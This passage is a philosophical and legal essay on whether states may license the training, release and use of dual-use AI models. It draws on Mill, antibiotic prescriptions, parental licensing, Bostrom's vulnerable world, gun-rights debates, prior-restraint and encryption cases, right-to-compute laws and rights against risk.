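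Mill also treated sellers differently from buyers. He thought trade affected the public and was therefore society's business, and he objected to restricting the sale of poisons because it infringed the buyer's liberty. He was willing to let only people of known good character keep public houses, and to withdraw the licence of a house where criminals met to plan crimes. A company that sells access to a powerful model has more in common with the keeper of a public house than with someone buying poison. A follower of Mill could therefore accept a licence for the company and a register for its users. But if the licence required the company to turn the researcher away, the state would be restricting her just as much as if it had refused her itself.

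### Antibiotics

Antibiotics are a useful test because even some of the strongest critics of prescription requirements make an exception for them. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan argues in Cato Unbound's *Respect Patients' Choices to Self-Medicate* (2017) that patients have a right to buy medicines without a prescription and to use treatments that regulators have not approved. She points out that the law already lets people climb cliffs without ropes, and argues that it should also let them take medical risks with their own bodies. Yet she accepts rules for antibiotics, because careless use spreads resistant bacteria to people who never agreed to the risk. According to Anomaly's review of her book *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, Flanigan thinks nobody has a right to spread such bacteria, just as nobody has a right to celebrate New Year's Eve by firing bullets into the air over London. According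 to a 2019 article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, there is a strong argument that only antibiotics should require a prescription.

The exception may be hard to keep narrow. *It Only Affects Me* (2022) argues that Flanigan's reasons for regulating antibiotics would also support regulating many other medicines and recreational drugs, and gives the example of varenicline, which helps people stop smoking. If a small risk to others is enough to justify regulation, people lose much of their right to self-medicate.

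The antibiotic case shows that the state may require permission from people who mean no harm, but it gives less support to a licence aimed at a few malicious users. Every course of antibiotics can add a little to resistance, so each patient contributes to the harm, whereas a well-meaning researcher who wants to use the AI contributes nothing to other people's attacks. The researcher also loses more by being refused. A patient with a cold loses almost nothing when a doctor declines to prescribe an antibiotic, because antibiotics do not work against viruses, but the researcher loses a tool that would have worked.

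For the harm principle to justify a prescription rule, the rule must also prevent some harm. Khan, Fareed and colleagues, in *Non-prescription antibiotics dispensing for common infections using simulated patients* (2026), found that people posing as patients could easily buy important antibiotics without a prescription, despite regulations. *Public Patterns and Determinants of Antibiotic Self-Medication and Antibiotic Knowledge* (2024) reports that self-medication is generally more common in developing countries, most of which sell antibiotics without a prescription. That is some evidence that prescription rules help, although people in those countries may also self-medicate because it is harder to see a doctor. A rule is least fair when careless buyers ignore it and careful ones obey it, because it then restricts mainly the people who posed the least danger.

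The Cato Unbound essay *Don't Let Medical Autonomy Become Abandonment* (2017) recommends a public health principle called the least restrictive alternative. Doctors do not confine someone with tuberculosis to a hospital until milder measures have failed. The essay suggests the state might likewise allow sales of medicines without a prescription until evidence shows that a prescription is necessary. For AI, this would mean trying labels, identity checks and monitoring before requiring a licence. The approach makes sense when early failures are small enough to learn from, but it would be reckless for a capability whose first misuse could start a pandemic.

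### Licences for parents

In 1980 the philosopher Hugh LaFollette proposed that people should need a licence to raise a child. He argued that the state should license an activity if it can harm others, doing it safely takes competence, and a reliable test of that competence exists. Drivers and doctors need licences for these reasons, and bad parents can do at least as much damage. Andrew Jason Cohen defends the proposal in *The Harm Principle and Parental Licensing*. Nobody would need permission to become pregnant or give birth, but if parents had no licence, the state would place their baby with licensed adoptive parents.

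Cohen thinks LaFollette's first condition is too broad, because almost anything can harm someone. Philosophers should not need a licence to write papers, for example, even though a paper can libel a rival. Cohen would require that an activity be statistically likely to cause harm, meaning a wrongful setback to someone's interests. Driving qualifies, because crashes injure slightly under 1% of Americans each year. Raising children also qualifies, since by Cohen's estimate the odds that a child is abused are more than three times as high. Cohen thinks medicine does not qualify, and that the state should rely on lawsuits and prosecutions there.

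Cohen's standard measures how often harm occurs but not how severe it is, so the case for licensing each user of an AI model looks weak by that standard. In the example of the million users, a randomly chosen user had only a one in ten million chance of causing a disaster. But if the disaster killed a million people, each user would cause an average of a tenth of a death. Road crashes, on Cohen's figures, kill about one American in 8,600 each year. It would be hard to defend requiring licenses for drivers but not for users of the AI model, so severity has to count as well as frequency.

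Most people find parental licensing repugnant, and Cohen asks them to work out why. Suppose licences were certain to end all child abuse and halve violent crime. Someone who would then accept licensing objects only to the evidence, not to the principle of restricting people in advance. Cohen admits that the evidence is not good enough yet, because existing questionnaires wrongly flag too many harmless parents.

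Such tests can refuse more harmless people than dangerous ones, and the imbalance grows as dangerous people become rarer. Cohen cites an estimate that licensing would bar about 3% of parents. Suppose those 3% are the dangerous applicants, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly fails 5% of harmless applicants. Out of 100,000 applicants, it would correctly refuse 2,700 and wrongly refuse 4,850. If an authority used an equally accurate test on the million AI users, it would catch nine of the ten malicious ones and refuse about 50,000 harmless people, or more than 5,000 for every malicious user caught. The chance of disaster would fall from about 9.5% to about 1%.

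Unlike the researcher, parents also have great power over a particular person who cannot leave. Mill thought the state should closely watch how people use power over others, and he defended laws that forbade couples to marry unless they could show that they could support a family. Few liberals would defend those laws today. Mill's support for them shows that someone can accept the harm principle and still approve of severe restrictions, so the burden a refusal places on the person refused needs separate attention.

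### "Easy nukes"

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Almost nobody would want to destroy a city, but some people would, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

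The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing or global governance. Devastation here means a disaster at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or global economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

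Easy nukes are a serious problem for the view that the state may never restrict harmless people. A person who keeps a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass in a cupboard causes no harm. Yet it is hard to believe that the state would have to wait for each owner to start assembling a bomb before intervening, when failing to stop one of them would destroy a city. Mill's register would be of little use, since it would mainly help the police identify someone who had already killed hundreds of thousands of people. The second premise therefore holds in at least some extreme cases.

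However, the thought experiment is a poor argument for licences in particular. If the authorities licensed 100,000 people to own glass and batteries and misjudged one of them, that person could destroy a city. Bostrom imagines police raids, networks of informers and summary executions for possession, and calls this the optimistic scenario. If preventing harm were all that mattered, it would be hard to say where such measures should stop.

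Bostrom also argues that civilisation might well survive if making one small nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year, but probably would not if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions. For dangers like the pathogen, Bostrom suggests milder measures that would give partial protection, including background checks in some laboratories and licences for amateur biologists. Closely supervised companies could also make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own synthesis machines.

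Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* adds two ideas to Bostrom's. The first is to shrink the apocalyptic residual, the people who would want to destroy civilisation, by fighting totalitarianism. Ćirković argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies produce many of these people. The second is to map possible technologies in advance so that researchers can identify the dangerous ones. In the example of the million users, halving the number of malicious people would lower the chance of disaster from about 9.5% to about 5%. Turning away half of all users at random would have the same effect, but it would exclude half a million people. However, nobody knows how to halve the number of malicious people, while states do know how to issue licences.

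### Making the innocent pay for the guilty

The researcher objects in part that this reasoning could justify restricting anything, since criminals also use cars, telephones and libraries. Glod, in *Mill's Applications of the Harm Principle*, warns that treating every possible misuse as grounds for restraint would bring authoritarian control into every part of life. He adds that stopping people because of a remote chance of harm would probably do more harm than good, since most of what they do is neutral or useful.

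The first premise provides some protection, because it requires the capability to add a serious danger beyond what people could already do, and a library card adds very little. The principle of the least restrictive alternative provides more, because a state that has not tried an identity check cannot easily claim to need a licence. But Mill's warning was about officials, and officials would apply both limits, so the limits protect the researcher only if somebody outside the agency can enforce them.

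She could also complain that a licence is unfair to her even if it restricts no more than it should. Mill opposed limits on the number of beer shops partly on the ground that they inconvenience everyone "because there are some by whom the facility would be abused". One reply is that people owe each other a fair share of the burden of protection. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* points out that Mill himself thought everyone should bear a share of the labours and sacrifices needed to defend society and its members from injury. Taxpayers fund the police although most of them commit no crimes, and airline passengers queue for security checks although hardly any of them carry a bomb. Spending an afternoon on a licence application is a burden of the same kind.

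The burden isn't shared fairly, though, if it falls mainly on the applicants. The whole public gains from a safer model, so the public should pay for the vetting. A $5,000 fee would matter little to a large security company but might force someone who works alone to stop. Mill made the same point about taxes meant to discourage people from buying alcohol, writing that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" for those who cannot afford the higher price.

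The state could also compensate the people it restricts for fees, delays and lost contracts, as it pays landowners when it takes their land for a road. Although the authority would be paying people it suspects of planning an attack, some 50,000 of the 50,009 people refused in the example above would be harmless. A bigger problem is that some people would apply only to be refused and paid. Compensation in kind avoids this. An approved laboratory, modelled on Bostrom's supervised DNA companies, could run the researcher's exploit for her and give her the result. She would lose some privacy and speed but would still learn how serious the flaw was.

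Finally, the state could set only conditions that an innocent applicant can meet. Most people who fail a driving test can practise and try again. Cohen would similarly allow would-be parents several attempts and offer them classes. *How to Regulate the Right to Self-Medicate* notes that Flanigan's system leaves open how anyone would assess a buyer's competence, so abolishing prescriptions would not solve that problem. For a dual-use model, suitable conditions might include proof of identity, a secure computer and a short course on handling exploits. But if the state required a corporate employer, someone who works alone could not qualify however careful she was, and her lack of an employer would be little evidence that she was dangerous.

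If refused applicants could try again and the authority's errors on the two attempts were independent, the number of harmless people wrongly refused in the example would fall from about 50,000 to about 2,500. But the chance of disaster would rise from about 1% to about 1.9%, because some malicious applicants would get through on their second try. In practice the errors would often repeat, since an applicant with an unusual history would still have it the second time.

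### When the answer is no

These replies work best for people who apply and get their licence. The argument from fair sharing fails when the authority permanently refuses a harmless applicant. She loses the activity itself, while successful applicants lose only the few hours they spent applying, so they do not share the same burden. A defender of the scheme could say that everybody ran the same risk of a mistaken refusal, but that would be true only if mistakes were random, and people without an employer or a conventional career would probably suffer more of them.

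The reply about conditions holds only if the authority tells the applicant what is wrong and she can correct it, so it fails if the refusal rests on something she cannot change or on secret evidence she cannot answer. The reply about compensation holds in part. Money can replace lost income, and supervised access can preserve much of the work, but neither removes the suggestion that the state considers her dangerous.

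Any further justification has to come from the size of the danger, as it does for quarantine. Health officials may keep a traveller at home because she sat near someone with a deadly infection, even though she may turn out to be healthy. They are justified because they cannot yet tell whether she is infected, a mistake could kill many people, and she goes free when her test comes back clear. An authority that refuses a licence on similar grounds should give its reasons, let the refusal expire unless it finds new evidence, and leave the applicant some supervised way to continue. Such grounds could justify keeping a harmless biologist away from a model that gave real help with designing a pandemic pathogen. It is much harder to justify permanently refusing a harmless security researcher when the likely misuse is a break-in from which the victim can recover. Something like Mill's register would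 usually be fairer to her.

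## How strong is the freedom to build, publish and use dual-use tools?

Even if a state can justify restricting harmless people in principle, some of their freedoms may still be protected. Few people would accept a licence requirement for reading newspapers, for example, even if it kept a few readers from learning how to commit a crime. The third premise of the licensing argument is that the freedoms to build, publish and use dual-use AI are not protected in this way. Philosophers have had a similar dispute about guns, which most owners never use to hurt anyone.

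### LaFollette's case for gun control

In *Gun Control*, Hugh LaFollette (2000), who also proposed licensing parents, asks what kind of right gun ownership might be. He defines a fundamental right as one that does not derive from any other right and that protects an interest affecting anyone's chance of a good life, whatever that person wants. Free speech, for example, improves the lives of both a nun and a gambler. The state needs compelling reasons to restrict a fundamental right, but it can stop specific abuses, as when it protects religious freedom but forbids human sacrifice. Anyone who claims a fundamental right must also be able to answer the objection that granting it would harm society.

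LaFollette thinks gun ownership fails on both counts. A gun may help its owner get something she values, but owning one is not part of a good life in the way that speaking or worshipping freely is. He rejects the philosopher Samuel Wheeler's argument that the right to own guns is fundamental because they are the best means of self-defence. LaFollette replies that if every means to a fundamental interest were a fundamental right, most actions would be. He also thinks there is credible evidence that widespread gun ownership harms society.

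Owning a gun could still be a derivative right. LaFollette holds, on a principle close to Mill's, that everyone has a fundamental right to live as they wish as long as they don't harm others. This right protects activities that matter only to some people, such as having a pint with a friend. The state would wrong him by forbidding the pint without good reason, but it may stop him from driving afterwards because there is good evidence that drunk drivers endanger other people.

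The state needs less evidence to regulate some objects than others. LaFollette calls an object inherently dangerous if its nature or design is enough to predict, without statistics, that it will cause harm. Inventors made guns for armies, to kill and threaten people, and gunmakers have kept improving them for that purpose. Cars also kill many people, but engineers redesign them to be safer, and by the time LaFollette wrote, American deaths per mile driven had fallen by 75% since the 1950s. He concludes that the state may regulate guns in some way, but must show how much harm they do before going much beyond registration.

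For those stricter measures, the state should weigh the evidence of harm, how grave and widespread the harm would be, and the benefits of the activity. If the harm would be both grave and widespread, moderate evidence may be enough. LaFollette accepts that such rules restrict harmless people. Most drunk drivers get home safely, and most released felons would probably never shoot anyone, but the law restricts both groups because their members are more likely to do harm. He adds that a single drunk driver may hurt nobody, but a state that let everyone drive drunk would certainly cause deaths, even if nobody could predict who would die.

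He thinks the evidence favours gun control but is disputable. He cites a correlation across countries of 0.67 between gun ownership and murder rates, and of 0.84 for handguns, but accepts that cultural differences explain part of the link. He recommends treating handguns somewhat like dynamite, whose owners must pay for any harm it causes even if they were careful.

### Huemer's case for gun rights

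*Is There a Right to Own a Gun?* (Huemer 2003) starts from a presumption in favour of liberty. A person has a prima facie right to own a gun (one that strong enough reasons can override) unless there is a particular ground for denying it. One such ground would be that ownership endangers others, but Huemer argues that only excessive risks count, since almost everything people do carries some risk. When he wrote, about 77 million Americans owned guns, and the average American was fifty times more likely to die in a car accident than in a firearms accident. Ordinary owners are also very unlikely to commit murder. In the 75 largest American counties in 1988, more than 89% of adult murderers already had criminal records.

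Huemer then considers the argument from population misuse risk, although he does not call it that. Gun ownership might do great harm in total, and the state might be unable to identify dangerous owners in advance, so it could reduce the harm only by restricting everyone. Huemer replies that this is an argument for overriding the right and does not show that the right never existed. Similarly, a person would still have a claim to their car even if giving it to someone else would increase total welfare.

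Huemer thinks the right to own a gun is hard to override because guns protect people. In his example, a killer enters a bedroom where the victim keeps a gun. An accomplice runs off with the gun, and the killer stabs the victim to death. Huemer argues that the accomplice has done something almost as bad as murder, and that a gun ban would do the same to everyone who dies because the state took their gun. Most people who believe in rights think a judge may not convict an innocent defendant to prevent a riot that would kill several people. By the same reasoning, Huemer concludes that a gun ban is wrong even if it saves several times as many people as die because of it.

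The comparison with the accomplice is weaker if the ban also disarms the killer. A person who loses her gun may then be safer, even though some people in her position will die because they could not defend themselves. Whether she is safer depends on how often guns prevent crimes, which is hard to measure. Huemer cites surveys whose estimates average 1.8 million defensive gun uses a year. LaFollette had already objected to such figures because surveys overestimate how often rare events happen. Suppose that 50 people out of 5,000 report having used a gun in self-defence. If one in 200 of the people who never did so reports it by mistake, about half of the 50 reports are false.

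### Is an AI model like a gun?

By LaFollette's test, a general-purpose AI model is more like a car than a gun. Its developer trains it to be useful for many things and adds safeguards to reduce the harm, as engineers do with cars. A model trained only to write ransomware would instead resemble the bullets that LaFollette wants to ban outright because their only purpose is to pierce police officers' vests.

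The case for controlling a model is weaker because nobody designed it to do harm, so the state needs evidence that it is dangerous. But what a thing was designed for is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. By Huemer's rough estimate, American gun owners outnumber annual gun deaths by two thousand to one, so the average owner accounts for one two-thousandth of a death each year. In the earlier example of a million AI users, the risk of a disaster that killed a million people works out to an average of a tenth of a death per user, which is 200 times as much. If attackers already had a 0.7% chance of success without the model and it raised their chance to 1%, the model would add about 0.03 deaths per user, still 60 times the figure for guns. The AI figures are invented, and the real ones could be far lower. The example still shows how a model that nobody designed as a weapon could be more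 dangerous than a gun, and why LaFollette would accept weaker evidence for restricting it.

Huemer could reply that the average is misleading, because almost all users pose no danger. The security researcher would keep her prima facie right, and the state would have to override it. She could also use his argument about self-defence. If the authority refuses her a licence and an attacker then breaks into a client's network through a flaw she would have found, the authority has done something like taking the gun from beside the bed in his example.

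The analogy holds only in part. Victims usually survive a break-in, and the client could hire someone with a licence. Huemer also confined his argument to a complete ban on private guns. A licensing scheme that approves most applicants leaves them able to defend themselves, so his objection applies mainly to refusals and delays. The objection is weaker still for a model that can design pathogens. Such a model may help scientists develop vaccines, but hardly any of its users would need it to protect themselves from an attacker.

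### Training, publishing and using

Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, so a licence for training would apply directly to only a few companies. Their interest is mostly commercial, and a licence would not stop anyone from reading, writing or publishing research about AI. Smith's reason for regulating training as well as deployment is that a rival state could steal a model from an insecure data centre before its developer released it. The case for licensing training is weaker for smaller models, which university researchers train as part of ordinary scientific work. Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, an advocacy group that opposes such licences, warn that some proposals could make it illegal for universities and start-ups to train advanced models without approval.

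Publishing a model's weights matters most to people other than the publisher, because it lets them study the model, adapt it and run it where no company can watch or refuse them. These benefits are hard to separate from the danger, because they depend on the developer giving up control. But Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) point out that each component of an AI system can be more or less open, with its own trade-offs. A state could therefore require a license to release the weights while leaving the developer free to publish the research and the source code.

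The freedom to use a model matters to more people than the freedom to build or publish one. Someone who asks a model about her illness, or has it help her write to a newspaper, is using it to learn and to speak. Requiring a licence for all use of AI would be about as hard to defend as requiring one to enter a library. Requiring a licence only for getting a model to write working exploits would leave nearly all such use unrestricted. It would restrict the researcher's work, which is important to her, but LaFollette would probably class her interest in it as derivative.

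LaFollette's distinction between a good life and the means to it applies less well to AI than to guns. Paper and ink are also only means, but a state that decided who could buy them would control what people wrote. If people come to do much of their reading and writing through AI models, a right to use the models could become almost as important as the freedom of speech it serves.

### Prior restraint and the encryption cases

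England required printers to get a licence for books until 1695. Partly because of that history, American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means legally barring publication in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. When an official suppresses a book, the public cannot read it to judge whether the official was right. The official also has a reason to be too strict, since people will complain about a harmful book that gets through but may never hear of a harmless one that was blocked. If the state can only punish publication afterwards, it has to prove its case about something people have been able to read.

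The First Amendment's protection of speech does not completely rule out prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in the majority wrote that they could not say publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, because wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped that case after others published similar information.

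A 1990s dispute over encryption tested whether these principles apply to software. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts how Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption algorithm he had developed. Export rules required him to get permission from the State Department, which refused it for both an academic paper about the algorithm and the source code (the form of a program that people write and read).

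Bernstein sued and won. The district court held that the paper and the source code were both speech, and suggested that object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, was also protected. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled for Bernstein but left open whether object code was protected. It compared source code to the equations mathematicians use to express ideas. The government argued that it was restricting only what the code could do. The panel answered that people also write source code for others to read, and that the code does not lose protection merely because a computer can use it.

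That ruling no longer has legal force. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. Before they could rule, according to Rozenshtein, the State Department settled and let Bernstein post his paper and code. Other courts followed the panel's reasoning anyway. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but it upheld an order against distributing the code because the order targeted what the code did and restricted expression only incidentally. A court could therefore accept that model weights are speech and still uphold a restriction on distributing them.

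### Are model weights speech?

Rozenshtein argues that weights generally are not speech, because people do not use them to communicate. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert learns almost nothing from looking at billions of numbers. People usually share weights so that a computer can run the model. Rozenshtein also rejects the reply that weights are speech because they contain information about how the model works. He cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's argument that the First Amendment would protect everything if conveying information were enough to make something speech. For example, taking a padlock apart is a good way to learn how it works, and robbing a bank is a good way to teach bank robbery.

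A harder objection is that scientific data can also be unreadable. Nobody learns much from the raw output of a seismograph, yet the law may protect a scientist who publishes it. Rozenshtein answers that scientific data describe the world, whereas people mainly use weights to make a computer do something. Most people who download weights do use them that way, but some researchers publish and analyse weights to find out how models work, and a licence with no exception for them would restrict scientific exchange.

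Rozenshtein accepts that restricting weights could violate the rights of people who want to use a model, just as banning the sale of a video game could violate players' rights even if the game's object code is not speech. In 2024 Rozenshtein thought this exception mattered little, since most people used models over the internet and did not need the weights. The Hugging Face break-in two years later, when the company's staff had to fall back on an open-weight model, suggests the exception may matter more than it seemed.

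Critics of regulation rely more on what models produce than on the weights. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues from *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about what to show users as protected editorial judgment. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Bartholdi (2026) argues that this protection also covers a developer's choice of training data, goals and safeguards, and that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. The Abundance Institute, in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024), also argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

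These arguments are strongest when a model explains something or expresses a view. They are weaker for a working exploit, which a computer runs and the user may never read. The security researcher could plausibly claim a right to an explanation of how serious the flaw is, but she has a weaker claim to the attack program itself. The same model supplies both, which poses a difficulty for a licensing authority.

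In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They nevertheless classify limits on open release, or on access through a developer's servers, as an administrative prior restraint. If they are right, the state could still have to defend its licence as a restraint on speech even if it showed that weights are unprotected.

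Whether creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression appears to remain an open question. In mid-2026 the policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, was looking for the best facts with which to persuade a court that it is. Ball expected the courts to settle the dispute but thought its national security implications would make the case difficult.

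### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators want to protect computing by statute rather than wait for the courts. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was the first such law. It declares that the state constitution's protections for property and free expression include a fundamental right to own and use computational resources, which it defines to include hardware, software and machine learning. LaFollette would object that computers, like guns, are only means to an end, but Montana's legislators could answer that computers are hard to separate from speech.

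The Act applies to government actions that restrict the lawful use of computational resources and infringe those constitutional rights. Any such restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". An interest counts as compelling only if it is of the highest order in protecting the public and the government cannot achieve it by less restrictive means. The Act lists four examples:

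- making sure that critical infrastructure under an AI system's control has a risk management policy
- dealing with deception and fraud
- protecting people from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing nuisances from data centres

The list does not include cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it is not exhaustive, and preventing a pandemic would surely qualify. The state would find it harder to show that nothing milder than a licence would work. The Act explicitly counts a "permit" as a government action, so a Montana agency could not avoid the test by calling its licence something else. The Act does not affect federal law, so Congress could still require a licence in Montana.

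So far the Act has caused trouble over buildings. In August 2025 a company proposed a 5,000-acre data centre in Broadview, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require two-thirds of county voters to approve such projects. According to *How Montana's 'Right to Compute Act' stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026), county officials did not know whether the Act allowed them to regulate the development. The exception for nuisances may give them some power, but a broad right with a vague exception can discourage officials from using the powers they have.

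Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reported that the text of Montana's law is nearly identical to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that drafts legislation for state lawmakers. The article also describes critics who expect such laws to help mainly large companies. Other states have considered similar bills. An Idaho measure failed in committee. A New Hampshire bill with the same test as Montana's did not become law, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as sent for further study. New Hampshire's House had already rejected a constitutional amendment on the subject.

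The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, a bill that a House committee approved in June 2026, would protect the development and deployment of AI as well as its use. Restrictions would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, such as keeping critical infrastructure running or protecting vulnerable people from harmful AI-generated content. But the bill would bind only state agencies and local governments. It would mainly stop officials from creating a licence on their own initiative, since the legislature could still pass a licensing law.

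### How much evidence a licence would need

The different views of these freedoms lead to different burdens of proof.

| View of the freedom | What the state must show |
|---|---|
| A derivative right, as LaFollette understands it | Good evidence that the licence prevents serious harm, or moderate evidence if the harm would be grave and widespread |
| A weighty prima facie right, as Huemer understands it | For a complete ban, that it prevents many times more harm than it causes; for a milder restriction, probably less |
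| Ordinary commercial conduct under American law | A reasonable connection between the licence and a legitimate aim |
| Conduct that includes some speech | An important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, and no more restriction of speech than necessary |
| Fully protected speech, or computing under Montana's Act | A compelling aim and a narrowly tailored restriction |

Suppose that requiring a licence for AI tools that write exploits would prevent 100 break-ins a year, but would also allow 40 that researchers could have stopped if they had not been denied a licence. LaFollette might accept the rule because it prevents 60 break-ins overall. If, on Huemer's view, the benefits had to be five times the harms, the rule would have to prevent 200 break-ins. Nobody has measured how many break-ins a real licensing rule prevents or allows.

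For a model that can design pathogens, the same multiple would be easier to reach. In the earlier example of a million users, a test that refused about 50,000 harmless people lowered the chance of disaster from about 9.5% to 1%. If a disaster would kill a million people and attackers could do nothing without the model, the test would save an average of 85,000 lives. With a multiple of five, the licence would be justified unless the refusals caused more than 17,000 deaths, for example by delaying new medicines. If only one user in a million were malicious, that limit would fall to about 1,800. Huemer's view can therefore support a licence only if the state has a reasonable estimate of how many users are dangerous. LaFollette's view would let the state act on less evidence, such as repeated laboratory studies in which current models gave novices substantial help.

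Whether a licence passes the strictest legal test depends largely on what it covers. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check identities, monitor use and cut off an attacker, so the state would need evidence that these measures fail before it could require a licence from each user. The measures don't work reliably once the weights are public, so a licence for releasing weights is easier to defend as narrowly tailored, even though publishing is the activity the law is most reluctant to restrain.

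A court might still strike down the licence requirement as a prior restraint. The two justices in the Pentagon Papers case would have allowed a restraint only if publication would surely cause irreparable damage. The example doesn't meet that standard, because there is about a 90% chance that no disaster would happen even without a licence. A judge who reasoned like the one in the hydrogen bomb case would probably think a 10% chance of a million deaths was enough.

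## Rights against risk, and how much risk is too much

The fourth premise of the licensing argument is that the capability exposes people to more danger than anyone may impose on them without their acceptance. This is meant to explain why the public could object to the release of an AI model with a 10% chance of causing a million deaths, even though a court that blocked such releases would prevent a disaster only one time in ten. People's acceptance matters only if exposing them to a risk can wrong them, and philosophers have found it hard to say when it does.

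### The problem of paralysis

The philosopher Martin Smith (2024) begins *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* with an obvious wrong. Someone loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping man's head and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, and the man never finds out. He is unharmed, but a bystander would have been justified in using force to protect him, and the state may punish the person who pulled the trigger. The simplest explanation is that people have a right against being put at risk, as well as a right against being harmed.

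An unlimited right not to be put at risk would forbid almost everything. Making toast creates a tiny chance of a fire that kills a neighbour, and driving to work endangers every pedestrian on the way. The American philosopher Robert Nozick thought that risk raised serious difficulties for any theory of natural rights. Philosophers call this particular difficulty the problem of paralysis, because people who fully respected such a right could hardly do anything.

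Nozick suggested that Russian roulette differs from driving, mining or running trains because it has no value to society and is not a normal or important part of people's lives. Smith doubts that this is the reason. Making toast would be no worse if few people owned toasters. Nor would roulette be any better if a village played it every year by tradition. Under Nozick's test, an AI model would also look worst in its first month and better as people got used to it, even if the danger stayed the same.

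The legal philosopher Stephen Perry denies that a risk is itself a harm. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, explains Perry's argument with a toxin that makes about a quarter of exposed workers ill. Each worker either has the traits that lead to illness or does not, and the 25% figure reflects only ignorance of which workers have them. Perry still thinks that imposing a risk can wrong someone, because people have an interest in being secure from harm as well as in escaping it.

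### A threshold or compensation

The philosopher Sune Holm examines two ways to defend the right. One is to set a threshold, so that people have a right only against risks above a certain size. If the threshold is one in 500,000, the risk from making toast falls well below it. But Smith describes a version of Russian roulette that also falls below it, in which the player first picks one of 100,000 revolvers at random and only one of them holds a bullet. Doing this to a sleeping man for fun would still be wrong.

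A threshold also gives odd results when many people share a danger. In an example Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond or a river. Using the pond creates a one in 1,000 chance of harming his only neighbour. Using the river creates a one in a million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If the threshold lies between those figures, he violates a right by using the pond but not by using the river. Yet his chance of harming somebody is 0.1% with the pond and about 63% with the river.

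Releasing a dual-use model is more like using the river, since an attack could hit almost anyone and each person's risk may be very small. A limit on the total chance of harming anybody would rule out the man's use of the river, but it would also forbid road traffic in any large country, where some deaths are certain every year. Holm concludes that the problem of paralysis seems to defeat a right against risk unless somebody can say where the threshold lies.

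The other defence of rights against risk relies on compensation. McCarthy accepts that imposing any risk on someone infringes a right, but denies that infringing a right is always wrong. Someone who suddenly falls ill may take another person's medicine without asking if she would otherwise die. Similarly, a driver with good enough reasons may endanger pedestrians if she compensates them.

It is unclear what she would be paying for. If she owes compensation for the risk itself, she owes it to every pedestrian she passes, and paying them all would stop traffic as surely as a ban. If she pays only when she hits someone, the people she endangered but missed get nothing, although she infringed their rights too. Holm compares this to wanting to pay for a lottery ticket only if it wins. No payment can compensate a pedestrian she kills. Smith adds that rights count for very little if a wish for toast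 can outweigh one.

McCarthy says the difference between toast and roulette is that the roulette player intends to create a risk. Smith replies by imagining a man with a broken toaster. Someone offers the man a slice of toast if he plays the 100,000-revolver game on his neighbour. He wants only the toast, but playing is hardly better than it would be if he wanted to endanger the neighbour.

Smith proposes to judge risks by how normal the harm would be as well as how probable it is. If a toaster kills a neighbour, something must have gone wrong, such as an electrical fault, and investigators would look for it. If the revolver fires in Russian roulette, bad luck is enough to explain it. By this standard, releasing a model that attackers can easily use is closer to Russian roulette, because an attacker can succeed without anything malfunctioning. Releasing a model that could do harm only after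 several safeguards had failed would be closer to using a toaster.

Steigleder tries to balance people's right not to have others expose them to serious risks without sufficient reason against their right, within limits, to do things that endanger others. This approach fits ordinary life better than a single threshold does, but which risks it permits depends on which reasons are sufficient.

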